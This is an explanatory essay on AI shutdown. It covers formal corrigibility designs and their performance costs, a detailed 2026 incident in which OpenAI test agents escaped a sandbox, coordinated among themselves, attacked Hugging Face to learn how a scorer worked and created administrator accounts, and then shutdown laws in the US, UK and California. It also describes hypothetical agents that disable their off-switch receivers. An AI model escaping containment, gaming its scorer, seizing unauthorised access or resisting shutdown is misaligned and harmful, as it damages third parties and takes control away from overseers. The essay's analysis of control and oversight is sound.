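Hudson's corrigibility transformation scores each action as if the agent had refused shutdown, then adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent gets its score when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, so it gains nothing by altering its goal or beliefs afterwards.

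The method covers any change to the agent's goals that people send through designated channels, and treats shutdown as one such change. This breadth is useful because developers may need to correct a goal that they specified badly or that the agent learned wrongly. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require the agent to care about people, but it excludes goals that make their own preservation an end in itself.

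The agent must be able to predict how each action would turn out if it refused shutdown. As with any agent, a bad prediction could make a harmful action look good. Because the method discourages interference only when it has a downside for the agent, Hudson advises building the channels so that disrupting them always has at least a small downside.

### What developers ask of deployed models

AI companies have published less formal rules. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, but may object openly. OpenAI's Model Spec lists self-preservation and evading shutdown among the goals its models should not adopt for themselves.

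Thornley calls this kind of training "reliable aversion". He expects developers to rely on it, and on training agents to do what people want, before they turn to a design like his. He doubts that it will be enough, partly because "resisting shutdown" is a complicated idea. It includes staying on by manipulating the user, for example, but not staying on by satisfying her. Having no preference between lengths is much simpler to teach.

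Thorstad notes that in Palisade Research's maths test, one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance that continued despite a clear instruction to stop. This suggests that current models usually obey such instructions, but it falls well short of the guarantee that the formal designs aim for.

### Thorstad's charge of lost performance

Thorstad objects that designs like Thornley's make agents worse at their jobs, which he calls a "safety tax". For example, an agent might be in a grid with a coin worth 2 that it can reach before the time limit, and a coin worth 4 that it can reach only by pressing the delay button. If it can collect only one, an ordinary agent presses the button every time and gets 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 51.

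Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit in absolute terms. As a share of the total, it stays below half when there are two run lengths but could approach nine-tenths with ten. The high usefulness scores in the experiment don't measure this loss, because each run is scored only against others of the same length, so an agent that stops early and takes the coin worth 2 gets full marks. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness.

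In the wider world, Thornley doesn't expect his agents to choose at random how long they run before shutdown, but the design still has a drawback. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running the next day. The chance of being shut down before then is 99 per cent if it steals and 1 per cent if it works.

| | Stops early | Stops late | Expected earnings |
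|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | $3 |

The agent steals because theft pays a dollar more whether it runs for the shorter or the longer time. Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax evader who expects to be better off not having paid, whether or not they go to jail. The reasoning leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but replies that people can switch the thief off and retrain it to dislike stealing, and that it won't resist. That is a good answer for small thefts, but not for harm that nobody can undo. Each round of retraining may also cover only the kinds of misconduct that people have already seen.

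Thorstad's criticism is therefore strong for agents that are supposed to get more running time by behaving well. It is weaker when somebody else sets the running time, as when a company runs an agent for eight hours whatever it does, because an agent that can't affect when it stops loses nothing by ignoring its stopping time.

Other designs have different drawbacks. A robot in the off-switch game takes up people's time with questions. In the original example, waiting was worth 4 more than acting, so asking is worthwhile only if the burden on the person is less than 4. Nayebi's agent asks even when it knows better than the person, which lowers the average in the software-update example from 5.25 to 5. Hudson proves that the transformed goal does as well as the original until people ask for a change, but the proof assumes that the agent finds the best action.

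Thorstad argues more broadly that people should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before devoting resources to preventing it. That is reasonable for a system that can do little harm, but developers of a system that could do great harm may have to choose a design before they have that evidence.

### A solar-powered rover with a radio off-switch

All these designs concern what an agent does about an order to stop. A machine that controls its own power can also stop, or keep going, in ways nobody ordered. One example is a rover that runs on solar panels and a battery, is too far away for anyone to reach, and can be switched off only by radio message. In the table, "paper" marks an answer that follows closely from the published design, and "inferred" marks one that applies the design to a case its author doesn't discuss.

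| Design | Does it keep its receiver working? | Is a flat battery like an order to stop? | Does it recharge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Yes, while it is unsure what people want and trusts their judgement (paper) | No, it is a random failure (paper) | Yes, if its work seems worthwhile (inferred) |
| Thornley | It won't pay to disable the receiver (paper), or to repair it just so that orders get through (inferred) | No, if "shutdown" means receiving a signal (paper) | Yes (inferred) |
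| Nayebi | It won't disable the receiver (paper), but may leave a broken one alone (inferred) | No, because nobody gave an order (inferred) | Yes, if people approve (inferred) |
| Conitzer | Yes, if a message is its easiest way to be off (inferred) | It depends on the wording of the goal (inferred) | Perhaps not (inferred) |
| Hudson | It won't pay to disable the receiver (paper), but may switch it off to save power (inferred) | No, because nothing came through the designated channel (inferred) | Yes, if its original goal needs power (inferred) |

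*The Off-Switch Game* distinguishes a person's decision to switch a robot off from a random failure such as a lightning strike. A person presses the button because the robot's action is bad, so the robot can learn from the press. It learns nothing from a battery running down, which happens whether the action is good or bad, so it has no reason to welcome that kind of shutdown.

Thornley describes a similar case in which a robot that collects rubbish can cross a busy road immediately or wait for a gap. Crossing immediately carries a 50 per cent chance of a crash that would disable it. He defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a crash doesn't count. The robot expects to do 2 units of work if it crosses immediately and 3 if it waits, so it waits. A rover with the same design would recharge for the same reason. But if its designers defined shutdown as any loss of power, the rover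 would have no preference between a flat battery today and one next year, so it might not spend an hour in the sun to keep its battery from going flat today.

The receiver is a more serious problem. Suppose the rover uses 100 watts, 5 of them for its receiver. Switching off the receiver blocks the order to stop and leaves slightly more power for work. Thornley's argument works only if resisting shutdown has a downside for the agent, and Hudson's only if disrupting the channel does. Neither condition holds here, so both rovers might switch off their receivers simply to get more done, without aiming to avoid shutdown. Engineers could prevent this by wiring the receiver so that the rover can't turn it off, or by sending its work instructions over the same radio.

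Nayebi's rover would leave the receiver on, since access to the off-switch ranks above the job. But his formula, at least in its one-round form, penalises any change in whether the switch works, so repairing a receiver that a dust storm had already broken would count against the rover. Designers could fix this by penalising only changes for the worse. Nayebi mentions that the caution score could also protect the power supply, which would give the rover a further reason to recharge. It would still have to wait for permission, and the battery might run flat if nobody answered.

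Conitzer asks whether the goal should be to press the button or to be shut down, and suggests combining them, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down. If the solar-powered rover's goal were only to be off, it could park in the shade. Its panels might restart it the next time light reached them, so it would do better to break them first. If its goal were to be off because of the radio message, a flat battery would get in the way, so it would recharge while it waited for the message.

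Suppose the radio fails and somebody throws a tarpaulin over the rover's panels. In the off-switch game, the rover should stay where it is if it realises that a person did this on purpose, because the tarpaulin is then as much evidence of what that person wants as a press of the button would be. Thornley's rover has received no signal, so it treats the tarpaulin as another hazard, like the traffic, and may drive out from underneath. The same problem could arise with a machine on mains electricity. An agent that readily obeys a shutdown signal might still use resources to stop somebody pulling its plug, unless its designers had taught it that losing power in that way is also a shutdown.

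## Who orders a shutdown, how quickly, and what it costs

Even an agent that accepts shutdown needs somebody to shut it down. The people responsible have to go through five steps:

1. Notice that a system is doing something dangerous.
2. Attribute the danger to a particular system and find out who runs it.
3. Decide that stopping it is worth the cost.
4. Order the stop, through somebody who can carry it out.
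5. Confirm that the whole system has stopped.

Opening a breaker to cut the power takes a moment, and OpenAI's Control Room ends a job within 35 seconds. But in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the steps that depended on people took weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a stronger research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on keeping them off the internet.

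OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' records. The groups found that about 1,200 agents had shared information on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the groups told Forlini (2026) that the agents expected the test's automatic scorer to catch them cheating, and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents were not trying to avoid being switched off.

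Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The date the intrusion ended comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take it offline |
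| 7 July | Security testing resumes |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives the agents internal data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert |
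| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model |

### From the first warning to the first stop

The agents had been reaching the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. OpenAI learned of their intrusion into Hugging Face a week after it ended.

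Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. The first and last recorded actions against it were about four and a half days apart, and much of the intrusion fell on a weekend. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

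OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the security test and knew that agents were using the message board to move through the network, but saw no need to stop the test. Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, repaired the software and restarted testing two days later, before the leaders responsible for incidents understood what the message board was for.

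So parts of OpenAI had noticed the problem well before the company as a whole, but the information had not reached anyone who both understood it and could order a stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Better monitoring would help, but someone would still have had to treat the June alert as a reason to stop.

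Even on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. If staff had paused the tests within half an hour of the alert and investigated afterwards, they would probably have prevented all of this.

### Whether a power cut would have stopped the agents

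The agents were working from OpenAI's research environment, part of which ran on a cloud company's service. They used other people's computers as relays and storage, and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but the models that generated those commands ran on machines OpenAI controlled. Cutting power to those machines on 8 July would almost certainly have stopped the agents before they got into Hugging Face.

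Cutting the power would have been unnecessarily crude, because software commands were enough when OpenAI's staff finally decided to stop the tests. The company found little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. A power cut at a cloud company's site might also have affected customers unconnected to the tests.

The fifth of the six premises in the case for cutting the power, that people notice the danger and decide to act in time, was the only one that clearly failed. The machines ran on mains electricity, OpenAI could stop them, and the models were not running anywhere it couldn't reach. This is reassuring about whether off-switches work, since a stop would have been easy, but much less so about whether people will use them when needed.

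Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its servers by cutting their network access, and it left the power on. Cutting the power to those servers would also have shut out the agents, but it would have shut down part of Hugging Face's service and left the agents running at OpenAI.

Cutting the power and later restoring it would not have removed the administrator accounts that models had created either. On 19 July, in a separate test, a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Staff then had to remove 22 of these accounts.

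Confirming the shutdown took longer than ordering it. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was off. Six days later they found another version still in light use. A company shutting down a model needs an up-to-date list of every version and where each one is running, or it may announce the shutdown before it is complete.

### Finding out whose AI it is

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had carried it out but not which one. It could not tell whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight model on private machines, so a government with the legal authority to order a shutdown that day would not have known whom to order.

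OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. The companies then realised they had been investigating the same incident.

OpenAI began stopping its own tests the day before, and it did not need to know any of this to do so. An operator is in a much better position to act early than a victim or a government, because it can stop a misbehaving system first and find out later what the system has done. A victim or a government usually has to identify the system before it can stop anything beyond its own network.

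In exercises that RAND ran in 2025, participants played members of a simulated National Security Council during an AI crisis. A central problem was working out who or what had caused the crisis, because their choices depended heavily on the answer. They might retaliate against a foreign government that had attacked, but they might need the same government's help if an AI was acting without orders. A council that wrongly blamed the government could start a conflict with a country whose cooperation it needed, while the AI kept running.

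Such exercises are useful for finding missing preparations, such as a phone number for the person at each company who can stop a model. They can't predict what a real council would do, because participants know that nobody will die if they choose badly. OpenAI has begun some of the preparation internally. It plans to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause a job, isolate a system or approve a restart.

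### Why a working switch may go unused

A rough calculation shows why Vermeer may be right that companies would leave even a simple off-switch unused. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a model, or about $27 million a day. It sees signs of a problem that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so shutting the model down for a day to investigate would be worthwhile for society as a whole, even if customers lost as much as the company did.

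The company may see it differently, because other people would suffer most of the harm. It gains from stopping only if

p × s × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size, s is the share the company expects to pay for and C is what the shutdown costs it. If the company expects to pay for a fifth of the harm, the left side is 0.01 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $20 million. That is less than the $27 million it would lose, so it keeps the model running.

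Competition makes the decision harder for the company. If 2 per cent of its customers switched to a rival during the shutdown and stayed for a year, it would lose another $200 million. Society would lose much less, since those customers would still have a service. A rule that made every developer shut down at the same time would protect the company from this loss, but its customers would then have no other service to use.

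However, the OpenAI staff who let the test continue in June seem to have misjudged how serious the problem was. Lost revenue is a poor explanation for their decision, since a test has no customers and stopping it would have caused little more than a delay. Higher fines would do little to prevent a mistake like that, but a rule to pause first might help a great deal.

OpenAI did later accept greater disruption to its work. In August it was still holding back some work on its models and had delayed its Astra model, according to Axios. In September it paused its most advanced training for 11 days. So companies will sometimes stop valuable work, at least after a public failure. By late August OpenAI had also received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and other states had told it to preserve documents, which made it riskier to carry on as before.

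The harm a shutdown does also depends on who relies on the model. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, and says this took hours instead of days. If a government had responded to the attack by shutting down all the strongest models, it might have taken away the tools defenders were using to investigate.

### Keeping a weaker model ready

Something like this happened to Hugging Face, for a different reason. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it.

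The same idea could make shutdowns cheaper. A developer would keep an older or weaker model with a good safety record ready, and send customers' requests to that model whenever the main one had to be stopped. In the example above, if the substitute preserved nine-tenths of the revenue, a day's shutdown would cost the company $2.7 million instead of $27 million. That is less than the $20 million of harm it expects to pay for, so it would now choose to shut the main model down.

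A fallback model works better with a software stop than with a power cut. If staff stop the dangerous model by refusing requests sent to it, its chips become free to run the fallback. If they cut the power to the building, any fallback there stops too, and the company needs spare chips at another site. A plan to cut power at several sites at once should therefore leave somewhere for the fallback to run.

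The substitute also has to be different enough from the model it replaces to avoid sharing its fault. An earlier version may have the same fault, particularly if the developer trained both the same way. When OpenAI shut down its research model, it also stopped the models derived from that one. The safest substitute may come from another model family or even another company, though customers' software is then less likely to work without changes.

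A fallback that sits unused may fail when needed, as backup generators sometimes do. A hospital that relies on a strong model to sort urgent cases might find that a weaker one makes dangerous mistakes. A sensible precaution would be to switch to the fallback for an hour every month or so, at a quiet time, and see what goes wrong. For tasks that no weaker model can do safely, the fallback has to be people who still know how to do the work.

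### The AI Kill Switch Act

Company policies don't help if the company refuses to act. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the federal government order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. The sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, so the bill was written before its sponsors could have known about OpenAI's role.

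The bill covers companies that offer large AI systems to others. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days to write rules requiring each of them to be able to:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also lists throttling, or slowing a system down, among the capabilities that developers would have to maintain. Under the bill's text, however, the Secretary must only consider requiring throttling, disabling a single ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

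#### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
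- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any damage, so the government could act before anyone was hurt. But the incident must already have happened, so strong evidence that a system was about to do something terrible would not be enough for an emergency order unless the system had already concealed something or pursued a goal of its own.

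The fourth kind is very broad. An agent that cheats on a customer's programming task is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out closing a whole service over one case of cheating. But a company might find it hard to tell which everyday failures it had to report. It would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time if the system is still doing damage.

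#### Which companies it covers

A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Air and colleagues' figures imply a price of $2.50 to $4 an hour for one H100 chip. At that price, $100 million would rent 16,384 chips, the number used in Meta's Llama 3 run, for roughly 64 to 102 days.

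These tests exclude many small developers, but also some systems that could be dangerous. A new model might earn nothing in the year before its release, and a developer that only publishes its weights for download may not count as offering a service. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, and could consider how developers release their weights.

Rep. Ted Lieu's bill might not have covered OpenAI's July incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, while the break-in began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the test ended once the agents were inside another company's servers, and that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. But the bill has a serious weakness if lawyers would have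 to settle that question before anyone could apply it to the best-known case so far.

#### After the order

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, tell affected users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had done so. The Secretary would then check by audit, inspection or other means. This requirement is sensible, given how long OpenAI took to confirm its own shutdown.

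The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so it could restart the system if the alarm proved false, but the weights could still be stolen or misused. OpenAI encrypted its research model and restricted access to it, according to OpenAI (2026), which keeps the evidence but makes a restart harder. The bill has no such requirement.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but its petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The text leaves open whether that court could suspend the order while it considered the case.

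Ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million. A company whose system brings in more than $7.3 billion a year could pay the larger fine every day and still have revenue left, before other expenses. The government would have to hold a hearing before fining anyone, though the Attorney General could separately ask a court to make the company comply.

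Under another clause, a violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This would protect a company from punishment for a minor fault in its records, but it might also protect one whose off-switch had been broken for four weeks, even if someone had needed to use it during that time.

#### Nothing about electricity

The bill's orders would go to the AI company, not to the utility or the owner of the data centre. The company could comply entirely through software, and the bill contains nothing about cutting electricity. This makes sense if the company cooperates and has a working stop command, because software can stop one model without cutting power to a whole building.

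If the software fails or the company ignores the order, the Secretary would have fines and the courts, but no express power to have somebody open a breaker. An amendment could fill this gap by requiring each company to name the sites where a covered model runs and the people who can cut the power there, including from batteries and generators. The government would then have a physical backup that it would not need to use in ordinary cases.

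At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, so he will be better placed to promote a new version if this one fails.

### Data centres in Britain and models in California

A British amendment proposed a power to shut down data centres in an emergency, but the government refused to accept it. Such a power is attractive because it doesn't depend on the AI company's cooperation or on software that an AI might have altered.

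Cutting a data centre's power could disrupt thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the emergency, and its backup generators would have to be switched off too. The legal power to close data centres would also stop at the border. If a dangerous model were serving British users from computers in Texas, closing every data centre in Britain would not stop it. An order to the company could cover its computers in several countries at once, but would work only if the company obeyed.

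Ministers might be able to use more general powers instead. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate large data centres and let ministers give directions to regulated companies on national-security grounds. Relying on a general power avoids writing a special law for a rare event, but officials might have to work out during the emergency whether the power allowed a shutdown.

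California has gone further towards a shutdown power aimed at AI. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety plans. The order revived the kill-switch idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Five days later, Newsom named four advisers and said the state was considering whether to require companies to develop an emergency shutoff (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

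Recommendations released on 18 November say companies should have to develop procedures for shutting down their models and have those procedures verified, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also require independent testing during training, not just after release. If lawmakers extended the shutdown power to training, it could cover an incident like OpenAI's, which H.R. 9917 might miss.

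None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. California is an unusually good place for such a state law because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. The state could order managers in San Francisco to stop computers in Texas or Virginia.

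Congress might limit what California can do. The original version of another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties don't obviously include obeying a shutdown order, but they would give a state some of the information it would need before issuing one. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, though the new text had not appeared by the end of November.

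### A switch in the wrong hands

The July incident partly supports Nvidia's objection that a kill switch would give hackers a target. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring tool and created administrator accounts for themselves. Similar agents might take over a central shutdown system to keep themselves running or to switch off somebody else's computers.

The objection that an attacker could misuse a shutdown system is strongest against a single remote control for all the world's chips. It is much weaker against H.R. 9917, under which the Secretary would send a shutdown order to people at a company instead of switching anything off directly. They could telephone to check that the order was genuine. Any company that hosts a model can already turn it off, so an attacker inside its network could already target that ability.

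Protecting a switch against misuse can also make it slower to use. If three managers have to approve a stop, one criminal or disgruntled employee can't shut down the service alone, but the managers may take hours to reach each other. A company could reduce the delay by letting any one of several people stop a model and requiring more of them to agree before it restarts. One person could still stop the model maliciously, but only until the others agreed to restart it.

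A government could misuse the power to order a shutdown. It might call a minor fault a loss of control in order to punish a company it disliked, or close a service that its opponents relied on just before an election. H.R. 9917 leaves some room for this. Its definition of an incident is broad, and the Secretary who issued the order would also decide the first appeal. Freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the unpublished information that companies submitted, so outsiders might struggle to check the reasons for a shutdown.

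As safeguards, the bill would require the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, report to Congress and keep the action proportionate, and a court could review the order. Supporters can also argue that without such a law, a few executives would decide alone whether to stop a system that endangered everyone else. That is a good reason to give the government some power to order a shutdown, but this bill limits that power too loosely.

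Supporters may also say that a wrongful shutdown does less harm than a late one, because a company can restart a model but nobody can undo deaths. This is usually right when the shutdown is short and customers have a fallback. It is less convincing when an order has no end date, and H.R. 9917 sets none. Lawmakers could make every order lapse after a week unless a judge renewed it. The judge would need to be ready to renew some of them, since OpenAI took ten days after its first stops on 19 July to find the last version of the model still in use.
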